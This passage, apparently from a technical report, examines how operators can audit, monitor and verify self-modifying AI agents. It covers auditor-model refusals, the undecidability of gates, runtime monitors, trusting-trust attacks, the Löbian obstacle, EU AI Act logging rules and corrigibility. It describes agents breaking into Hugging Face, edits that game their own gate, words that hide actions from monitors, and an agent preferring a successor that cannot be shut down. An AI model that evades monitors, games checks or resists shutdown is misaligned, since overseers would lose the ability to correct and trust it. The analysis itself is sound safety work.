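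Zhang and colleagues make two design choices that would matter for an agent that can modify itself. They assume that nobody can tamper with the trace, which wasn't true of every transcript in the Hugging Face case. They also shorten ordinary tool output to save space, while giving the auditor the agent's commands, messages and reasoning in full. This keeps harmful text in view, but the auditor may then see all of the agent's argument for a change and only part of the evidence against it. For the 2 percent tolerance, the tool output would include the bank entries that show whether anyone had deducted a fee.

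### Auditors that refuse to read

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR's researchers ran into similar filters at OpenAI until the company gave them an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

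The problem also affects routine monitoring. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the provider of their auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused 15 of the revised system's 347 requests. Fourteen of the 15 refusals came from harmful runs, which are the ones an operator most needs to audit. One refusal seems to have depended on the word "silently" in the agent's task, which was to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds. The provider accepted the request once the researchers deleted that word.

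They counted each refusal as a detection, reasoning that a failed check should stop the agent. Without those cases, the detection rate of 72.8% could fall as low as 55.6%. The policy is sensible for an operator, but nearly a quarter of the detections came with no explanation for a person to read. An agent or an attacker could also exploit refusals. If refusals stop the agent, anyone who can put alarming words into its input can shut it down, and if the operator ignores them, the same words will hide an action from review. An operator can test its auditor beforehand on the records of a past attack, and can keep a second model ready on its own machines.

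### What a sample can reveal

Operators who can't afford to audit everything may review a random sample instead. If a share *p* of all actions is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* actions contains at least one of them is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If one action in ten is bad, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include a bad one. If one in 1,000 is bad, the chance falls to 9.5 percent, and the operator would have to review about 3,000 actions to raise it to 95 percent. Sampling therefore measures common faults well but is likely to miss a rare one. The invoice agent might change its tolerance once a year, so the finance manager should review every edit to the script and sample the ordinary matches.

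Small samples also give imprecise estimates, even for questions they suit. METR sampled 30 agents at random to estimate how far one leading agent's influence had spread, and found that 9 of them (30%) had received work that could be traced back to that agent. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

An agent that learned which words trigger an audit could avoid them, but it can't know which actions a random sample will include. The operator can also send the auditor sampled actions that no rule selected, to find out what the rules have missed.

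### How many alerts a person can handle

Each layer reduces the work for the next, but the last layer is a person with a fixed number of hours. Suppose the wholesaler's agents complete 1,000 runs a week, of which 10 are harmful, and each alert takes half an hour to investigate. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on their test runs, the manager would receive about 66 alerts a week, 7 of them correct, and would need 33 hours to investigate them all. At the rates from their validation runs, the manager would receive about 247 alerts and need 124 hours.

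One person working on these full time can review 80 alerts in a 40-hour week, which leaves 167 waiting. After four weeks the backlog is about 670 alerts, and a new one would wait more than eight weeks. The system would still have flagged the harmful run within seconds, but if it lets the agent continue after raising an alert, the alert is of little use by the time anyone reads it. Sorting the queue by seriousness helps, provided the auditor's judgement of seriousness is better than the one behind the June 27 decision to let the run continue.

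OpenAI has since set deadlines for its staff. It is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to stop a test when nobody answers the page.

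OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, and it hasn't published how many false alarms the same settings would produce in an ordinary week. If there are many, staff who have half an hour for each will either stop a lot of harmless work or become quick to dismiss alerts as false.

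The rule about pausing changes whom a backlog affects. At the wholesaler, an edit to the matching script could wait for the finance manager while version 41 kept running. If the manager was busy for a week, the clerk would have more payments to check by hand, but no invoices would close under a rule that nobody had read.

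## What mathematics rules out, and what it leaves possible

The wholesaler holds edits for the finance manager because the available auditing models miss some bad edits and flag some good ones. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can work out, shows that no auditing program can judge every possible edit correctly.

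### An auditor that is always right

Suppose the wholesaler forbids the agent to delete the ledger. It wants an auditor that examines any new version of the agent, always finishes, and correctly answers whether that version will ever delete the ledger. To see why no such auditor can exist, take any program P and any input *x*, and imagine that the agent proposes this script:

1. Run P on *x* in a sandbox, where it can't reach the ledger.
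2. Delete the ledger.

The script reaches its second line only if P finishes, so the ledger is safe if P runs forever. A correct verdict on the script therefore shows whether P finishes on *x*. With such an auditor, anyone could answer that question for every program and input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Even a very short P can be too hard for an auditor to check in practice. P might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that there is no such number, but they haven't been able to prove it. To approve this script, an auditor would have to know that no such number exists.

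In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which is easy. The wholesaler could also check whether a script contains the command for deleting files, but a script can assemble that command from harmless-looking pieces while it runs.

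Strictly, Rice's theorem is about the output a program computes from an input, but an agent acts and receives replies over time. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents by treating the task and any random events as the input, and the whole interaction history as the output.

### Programs that consult their own auditor

Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, gave a more direct argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He supposed that someone had written a perfect virus detector, and described a program that runs the detector on itself. The program does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if it doesn't, which makes the detector wrong in both cases.

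Cohen used the same trick on the question of whether two versions of a program do the same thing, which matters more to the operator of a self-modifying agent. Each version runs the detector on the pair. If the detector finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, and they behave identically. The detector is wrong either way, so no auditor can always tell whether an edit has changed what the agent does.

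An operator also can't forbid the suspicious behaviour outright, because legitimate programs can behave the same way. Cohen defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a version of itself. He pointed out that a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, fits this definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Similarly, if the wholesaler banned all self-modification, it would block the edits it wants its agent to make.

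In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the gates that decide whether an agent may keep a change. They call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it never rejects one. They prove that no automatic gate that always finishes can be both. Their counterexample is an edit that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. They acknowledge that the result nearly restates Rice's theorem, but the counterexample is also an extreme form of what happens in practice when an agent learns what its evaluator looks for.

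Moser and colleagues then consider possible ways around the theorems. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time on any given edit. Another program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate how often the gate accepts the edit and adopt the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which the theorems rule out. Hiding the gate from the agent makes the counterexample harder to build, but the counterexample still exists, and the agent can learn about the gate from its past verdicts. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because the person isn't part of the program. They therefore don't rule out relying on the finance manager's judgement, though the manager might still get the difficult cases wrong.

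### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any person. They imagined a control program that lets the system act only if its actions won't harm anyone. To show that such a program is impossible, they combined an arbitrary program with a harmful action, as in the two-line script above. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and concluded that no single algorithm can contain it in every case. They concede that approximate methods are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but not zero.

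Some journalists took the paper as proof that nobody could build a safe AI system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved that far larger programs, including an operating system, work as intended. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since its designers could prevent that.

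Alfonseca and colleagues thought formal verification, the use of proofs about programs, could handle only restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They thought it would be useless for a machine that has to deal with epidemics or climate change.

CSER is right about what the theorem shows. The finance manager has to judge the script the agent proposed tonight, which is probably a few dozen lines long and contains no search for unusual even numbers. But CSER's reply depends on the system having been built so that people can predict it. An agent with shell access, such as the Automaton, can run any program it writes or downloads. If its operator also rewards it for getting changes through the gate, difficult cases may turn up more often than they would by chance.

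### What self-modification adds

An agent that can rewrite itself might seem harder to predict, in principle, than one that can't. It isn't, as long as something underneath it stays fixed. A script does nothing until an interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions, reads it. If the interpreter never changes, the script is just data that the interpreter reads and sometimes alters, like the wholesaler's list of customers. One step of the agent is then

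*(sₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = F(sₜ, mₜ, xₜ)*,

where *s* is the script, *m* is the rest of the agent's memory, *x* is whatever arrives from outside, and *F* is the interpreter's fixed rule. The agent can change *s* every night without changing *F*. Any question about a self-modifying agent is therefore also a question about a fixed program with changeable data, and the halting problem already covers those. The same holds for an agent that retrains its model, if the weights are part of *m*.

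An audit of a self-modifying agent expires when the agent changes, so the accountants' approval of version 41 lapses when the agent installs version 42. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will stay safe after its next change. His proof applies Rice's theorem to staying safe after the change rather than to safety itself. He adds that checking after the change is too late to prevent harm, because the new version can already act. A gate avoids this problem by checking each version before the harness installs it.

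Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which is too strong. Suppose the agent may only choose a tolerance between 0 and 2 percent, and a fixed script applies it. The wholesaler can prove once that no invoice will ever close on a payment more than 2 percent short, even if the agent changes the tolerance every night. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such an agent is no longer general, but many operators would gladly accept that.

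None of this prevents an operator from recording everything the agent does. An interpreter that logs each instruction it executes produces a complete history, however often the agent rewrites its script, provided that the agent can't alter the interpreter. The limits on recording are mostly storage, cost and access. Undecidability limits what the operator can predict. An auditor can find out whether a script deletes the ledger within its first billion steps by running a copy for that long, but can't always tell whether the script will delete it later.

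### Stopping an action without predicting it

An operator can also block a forbidden action without knowing in advance whether the agent will attempt it. A monitor that controls access to the ledger can let the two-line script run P with no time limit and refuse the deletion if the script attempts it, so the monitor doesn't need to determine whether P will finish.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors of this kind, which watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors are examples. The paper showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps and nothing the program does later can undo it.

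Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it reads a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks any attempt to send. The wholesaler could use the same design to prevent the agent from closing invoices between an edit to the matching script and the manager's approval.

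Other reasonable rules aren't safety properties. If the wholesaler requires the agent to process every payment eventually, no finite record can prove a violation, because the agent might still process the payment later. Adding a deadline of three days makes the rule a safety property, because a record showing that a payment is still unprocessed after three days proves a violation.

Rules about the flow of information are harder to repair. Suppose the agent's weekly report must not reveal anything about a customer's bank balance. Whether a report breaks this rule depends partly on what the agent would have written if the balance had been different, and a monitor can check only the run that took place. For the same reason, a record of one run can't establish why an agent made a decision. Even a perfect trace of October 4 wouldn't have shown what the agent would have done without the instruction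 about the queue, so the finance manager needed the reruns.

An operator can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. For example, the wholesaler could keep bank balances away from the agent altogether, but then the agent couldn't do any useful work that needs them. Schneider notes that several monitors can run together and enforce all their rules at once, so an operator can build a complicated policy from simple parts. A monitor that can replace or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some further policies. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's analysis to account for events that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as the passing of time.

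### Changes that an auditor can verify

A monitor can protect the ledger from deletion, but it can't determine whether a tolerance of 2 percent is sensible. The wholesaler still needs a gate for edits, and it can have a reliable one if it doesn't require the gate to handle every possible edit. Evans (2017) writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, and takes the same view of computer security in general.

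One way is to restrict the language in which the agent writes its changes. If the agent can only fill in a table with a tolerance for each customer, ordinary software can check every entry, but the agent can't express a rule about foreign transfer fees unless someone has provided a column for it. In a richer language without unlimited loops, every script still finishes, but checking everything a script could do may take too long. A script with 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than any computer could check one by one. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point with chess, which has a finite number of positions but far too many for the game to be solved by listing them.

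Another way is to limit how long each test may run. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be both sound and complete if it runs each of a fixed number of proposals for a fixed number of steps and checks only what happens in those steps. An edit that runs the gate inside itself no longer causes trouble, because the gate takes more steps than it allows, so the edit runs out of time.

The guarantee applies only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises each time while the true score falls. Here is their construction with six tasks:

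| Update | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer but makes another wrong. The gate counts only the answers in the second column, so it accepts all three updates, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as at the start. This can happen without the agent deceiving anyone. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a much longer time limit, which would expose the loss. They don't know how fast the true score could fall if the agent learned when the longer tests took place.

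The wholesaler could also require the agent to attach a proof that each change has the property in question. Such a proof can be very hard to find, but a short program can check it by confirming that every line follows from earlier ones. If the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a change that lacks the property.

A gate based on proofs must refuse some good changes. Suppose every script that never deletes the ledger had a proof of this. A program could then list all the safe scripts by generating every possible proof in order of length. An auditor could run any script while checking this list, and eventually the script would either delete the ledger or appear on the list. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so some safe scripts have no proof. Moser and colleagues show that a gate based on proofs misses infinitely many real improvements.

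In practice, a more common reason for refusing a good change is that nobody found its proof in time. An auditor can handle this by classifying each change as safe, unsafe or unknown, and accepting only those it has proved safe. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 100 edits, of which 10 are harmful, and the auditor can prove that 60 of the 90 harmless ones are safe. It accepts those 60 and refuses the other 40, of which 30 are harmless. If the wholesaler sends the refusals to the finance manager instead of discarding them, the manager reads 40 edits instead of 100, and no harmful edit gets past the auditor. This guarantee applies only to harm that the proofs cover. If the wholesaler asks for proof that the script never accepts a payment more than 2 percent short, the auditor will still approve a script that accepts overpayments of any size.

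### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that would apply this standard to itself. His paper *Gödel Machines* describes a program whose initial code includes a proof searcher and axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and the measure of success, called utility. The searcher tries possible proofs until it finds one that a particular rewrite would be useful, and the machine then makes that rewrite. The machine can also replace the searcher, since it is part of the code.

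Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is the best one available, because the machine first has to prove that searching longer for an alternative wouldn't be worthwhile. Such a machine would be unusually transparent to its operator, since every self-modification would come with a reason that anyone could check. But the proofs would depend on the axioms, and the wholesaler can't write axioms that correctly predict how customers and banks will behave. This is one reason why practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use tests instead.

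There is also a logical difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose version 41 of an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It wants to install version 42, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same T. Version 41 can't check all of its successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general assurance that whenever version 42 proves an action safe, the action is safe. If *X* is the statement that some action is safe, and *Prov(X)* means that T can prove *X*, then version 41 has to prove

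*Prov(X) → X*

for every action. This looks harmless, but Löb's theorem makes it impossible for any useful T. According to the theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies to AI agents, a system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove *Prov(X) → X* only if it can already prove *X*. If version 41 could prove the general assurance, it could therefore prove that every action was safe, including deleting the ledger.

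The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* constructed to be equivalent to "if T can prove *L*, then *X*". If T proves *L*, it also proves that *L* is provable, and together these give *X*. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves *Prov(L) → Prov(X)*. If T also proves *Prov(X) → X*, then it proves *Prov(L) → X*, which is what *L* states. T therefore proves *L*, and so it proves *X*.

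Version 41 could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation could then prove less than its parent, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the agent can't affirm the soundness of even its own present reasoning, let alone its successor's. It also credits the original work with two constructions in which each agent in an endless line can justify activating the next without falling below a fixed level of strength.

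Later researchers have mostly changed the assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. In 2019, *Embedded Agency* had described the earlier results as limited to certain kinds of decision-making, such as settling for any option that is good enough.

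For now the obstacle hardly affects operators, because today's agents don't act on proofs. It would affect them if they relied on each version of an agent to verify the next. The wholesaler can avoid this by keeping a fixed proof checker on its own server and submitting every version's proofs to it. The people who chose the proof system then take responsibility for trusting it.

### When the inspecting tools are suspect

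That arrangement assumes that the checker on the server is the one the wholesaler installed. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how hard it can be to confirm this. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used the compiler for the programming language C as his example. This compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. His attack has three steps:

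1. He adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and secretly makes it accept a password of his choice.
2. He adds more code that recognises the compiler itself and inserts both additions into any new version.
3. He compiles this altered compiler, installs the result and restores the original source code.

From then on the source code of both programs is clean, so someone who read every line would find nothing, but each new compiler and each login program it produces contain the attack. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, Thompson actually carried out the attack inside his organisation. A colleague noticed it because a bug made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself.

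An agent that edits its own tools could cause the same problem, even by accident. Suppose the invoice agent improved the program that displays diffs, but the new version leaves out changes to itself and to the tolerance. The finance manager would read every diff and see nothing wrong. A version history wouldn't help if the manager viewed it with the same program.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) offers a partial answer. The investigator needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler of independent origin. They compile the source with the independent compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its bytes will differ because different compilers produce different machine code. The investigator then uses this result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler really came from that source,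 the second result should be identical to the suspect compiler. A difference shows that something is wrong, though the cause may be innocent, such as a timestamp in the file.

The independent compiler only has to be free of the same hidden attack, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to avoid detection. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is harmless.

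The wholesaler can apply the principle without compiling anything, by producing each diff with two unrelated programs, one of them on a machine the agent has never had access to, and comparing the results. The method works less well for a model's weights, because a repeated training run may not reproduce them exactly. The operator would then have to judge whether two slightly different models were close enough.

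### Unverifiability and guaranteed safety

Some researchers argue against verification in general, partly because every tool that checks another tool can itself be doubted. The best known of them is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita credits him with the term "unverifiability", which Yampolskiy applied to mathematical proofs and software as well as intelligent agents. Alfonseca and colleagues report that as early as 2012 he recommended never letting an AI out of confinement.

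Gumbau Mezquita formalises the regress. A supervisor weaker than the agent can inspect only part of the agent's behaviour, so the agent can evade it. A supervisor as general as the agent cannot itself be verified completely, and neither can the supervisor's supervisor.

This argument assumes that the supervisor has to understand everything the agent might do, but a proof checker doesn't have to. It can be a few hundred lines long, short enough for people to examine thoroughly, even if the agent that wrote the proof is extremely capable. A monitor that guards the ledger can be simple for the same reason. The regress can therefore stop at a small program for any property that the operator can state precisely and either prove or enforce. It remains a serious problem for properties that nobody knows how to define in code, such as honesty.

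*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) builds on this possibility by proposing to combine a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. It argues that society already demands strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI developers should have to demonstrate comparable guarantees above some level of risk. Under such a rule, a developer that couldn't produce the evidence wouldn't be allowed to deploy the system, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

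Both sides accept Rice's theorem, but they disagree about how much useful work an AI system could do within limits that allow proofs, and whether anyone could model the world accurately enough for the proofs to mean much. The invoice agent illustrates both positions. The wholesaler can prove that a short script never closes an invoice on a payment more than 2 percent below the amount due, but it can't prove in the same way that the tolerance will cost it little, because customers who find out about the rule may start paying 98 percent of every bill.

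## What an operator must record and what an AI must disclose

A proof can establish that the invoice agent never accepts a payment more than 2 percent short. The wholesaler still needs records to see how the rule works in practice, and it needs the agent to report problems that nobody designed a record to capture. Lawmakers have focused on records, and they place the duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. Duties on the AI itself come mostly from documents that developers write for their own models.

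### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Most of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) or systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement (Annex III). Matching a company's payments to its invoices isn't on either list, so the requirements below wouldn't bind the wholesaler. They probably would if the wholesaler also let the agent assess the clerk's work and recommend whom to promote.

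The AI Act uses "operator" for everyone from manufacturers to importers, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two roles that matter here are the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

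Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to identify situations that could create a risk or amount to a "substantial modification" of the system, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The Act therefore already treats logs as a way to detect changes to a system.

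Article 12 leaves the content of the log almost entirely open. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, which must log the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require the system to record its reasons or the log to be tamper-evident. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that ordinary application logs easily capture an agent's calls, but that an operator may struggle to prove to a regulator six months later that nobody modified them. A hash stored by a witness would supply that proof for everything logged before the witness's visit.

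*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems share work, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions isn't enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. For the 2 percent tolerance, such a log would show that the finance manager approved version 42 of the script, but not whether the manager had opened the diff or had clicked "approve" on 40 edits in a row.

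The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act requires enough understanding to supervise a system, but not an explanation for every decision.

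Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, providers under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* and deployers under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is short for an agent that modifies itself. The agent could still be closing invoices in May under a rule it changed in October, after the operator had deleted the log entry for that change. The Act also requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which an operator could reasonably take to mean that the record of a change should last as long as any version descended from it. A deployer that rents its model may never hold the model's logs, in which case its duty to keep logs would not cover them.

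None of these four articles applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028.

A high-risk system on the market before the new requirements start to apply to it is exempt from them as long as its design doesn't change significantly (systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case). The regulation has no exception for changes a system makes to itself, so an agent that redesigned its own harness in 2028 might bring its provider under the full requirements.

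### When a change makes a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires a new assessment after such a modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system.

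Applied strictly, this rule could require a new assessment after every retraining, so the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes to the algorithm and its performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The provider must also describe them in the technical documentation.

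Suppose the invoice agent were a high-risk system. Its provider could document that the agent may set each customer's tolerance between 0 and 2 percent, and test the whole range. The agent could then change a tolerance every night without a new assessment. If the agent rewrote the script to accept overpayments as well, the change would fall outside what the provider had documented, and the provider would have to determine whether it affected compliance.

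Many real changes are harder to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre with input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, considers a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer extends the system to internal promotions and adds an analysis of candidates' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear, according to the paper, if the retailer retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings menu, or receives a vendor update that replaces the underlying model. Lowering the cut-off can change who gets an interview even though it changes no code or training data.

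Whether a change requires a new assessment depends on what the provider wrote into the first one, and CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to write it. A broad assessment costs more at the start but avoids repeats later. For a self-modifying agent, it could also be so broad that it restricts nothing. An assessor should therefore ask for limits that software can check, such as the range of tolerances, and treat "improvements to matching accuracy" as too vague.

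The Act also leaves a gap in responsibility. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, but an agent that modifies itself can't become a provider because the Act defines one as a person or organisation. CERRE raises a related difficulty. A general-purpose system that gains tools and planning abilities might start to do high-risk work that nobody deployed it for, but the rule on changes of purpose assumes that somebody made a deliberate choice. CERRE asks for official guidance on who would be responsible.

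### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to the FDA. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a December 2024 version.

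A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan for the invoice agent, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The agent may set a tolerance from 0 to 2 percent for each foreign customer. It may not accept overpayments or change any other rule. |
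| Method | The harness replays the last three months of payments. It installs the new tolerance only if the clerk had accepted at least 99 percent of the additional matches, and it keeps the old version ready. |
| Impact assessment | Foreign customers owe about €500,000 a month, so the wholesaler can lose at most €10,000 a month. The finance manager reviews the actual loss every month. |

The plan spares the manager many small decisions and also limits gradual drift. Four increases of half a percentage point would use up the whole range, and the harness would block a fifth. The wholesaler has to store the plan and the code that enforces it where the agent can't edit them, or the agent could widen its own permission.

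An approved change to one AI system can make another perform worse. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and the first gives each patient a risk score before surgery. Its vendor recalibrates the score under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the system that monitors patients after surgery uses the same score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. Nobody has tested that system with the new scores, and it may perform worse even though it hasn't been changed. A plan should therefore name the other systems that depend on the part that may change. At the wholesaler, these would include any program that uses the list of paid invoices to decide how much credit a customer gets.

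A more basic limitation is that someone has to describe each type of change in advance. Developers build self-modifying agents partly to find improvements nobody thought of, and no plan will cover them. The agent has to report these changes to the supervisor, so its candour matters.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and two colleagues, is an early attempt to specify how an AI system should behave toward the people who supervise it. A corrigible system cooperates when its programmers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. For example, an agent whose goal is to close invoices will close fewer if someone switches it off.

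Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible AI system. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the failure. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. It may therefore create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

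The fourth demand is difficult even in theory, as the paper's example of a shutdown button demonstrates. Let *Uₙ* be the value of the agent's normal work and *Uₛ* the value it assigns to shutting down when someone presses the button. If *Uₙ* is 100 and *Uₛ* is 10, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. One proposed repair adds a compensating amount to the agent's score whenever someone does:

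*θ = E[Uₙ, button not pressed] − E[Uₛ, button pressed]*,

where *E* is the expected value given what the agent has done so far. Here *θ* is 90, so the agent expects 100 either way and gains nothing by interfering with the button.

Now suppose the agent builds a successor, and keeping the shutdown code would slow the successor enough to reduce the value of its work from 100 to 99. Without the code, the agent expects 100 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the successor ignores it, and the compensation still brings the total to 100. The agent therefore prefers the successor that can't be shut down, because the compensation only removes its reason to resist the button and doesn't reward it for keeping the shutdown code in its successor. Soares and colleagues tried several formulas, found none that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

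Today's agents don't maximise an explicit formula like this one, so the result doesn't predict how they will behave. But it suggests that an operator shouldn't expect a safeguard to survive self-modification just because the current version respects it. The wholesaler can keep the stop button in each new version by putting it in the part of the harness that the agent can't edit.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

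Several of the paper's demands also appear in leading developers' descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, asks the model to be proactively transparent with its "principals" (Anthropic itself, the operators that build products on Claude, and users). Claude should tell them about its motives, its reasoning and anything relevant to safety. It shouldn't deceive them or try to escape monitoring, and it should behave the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching.

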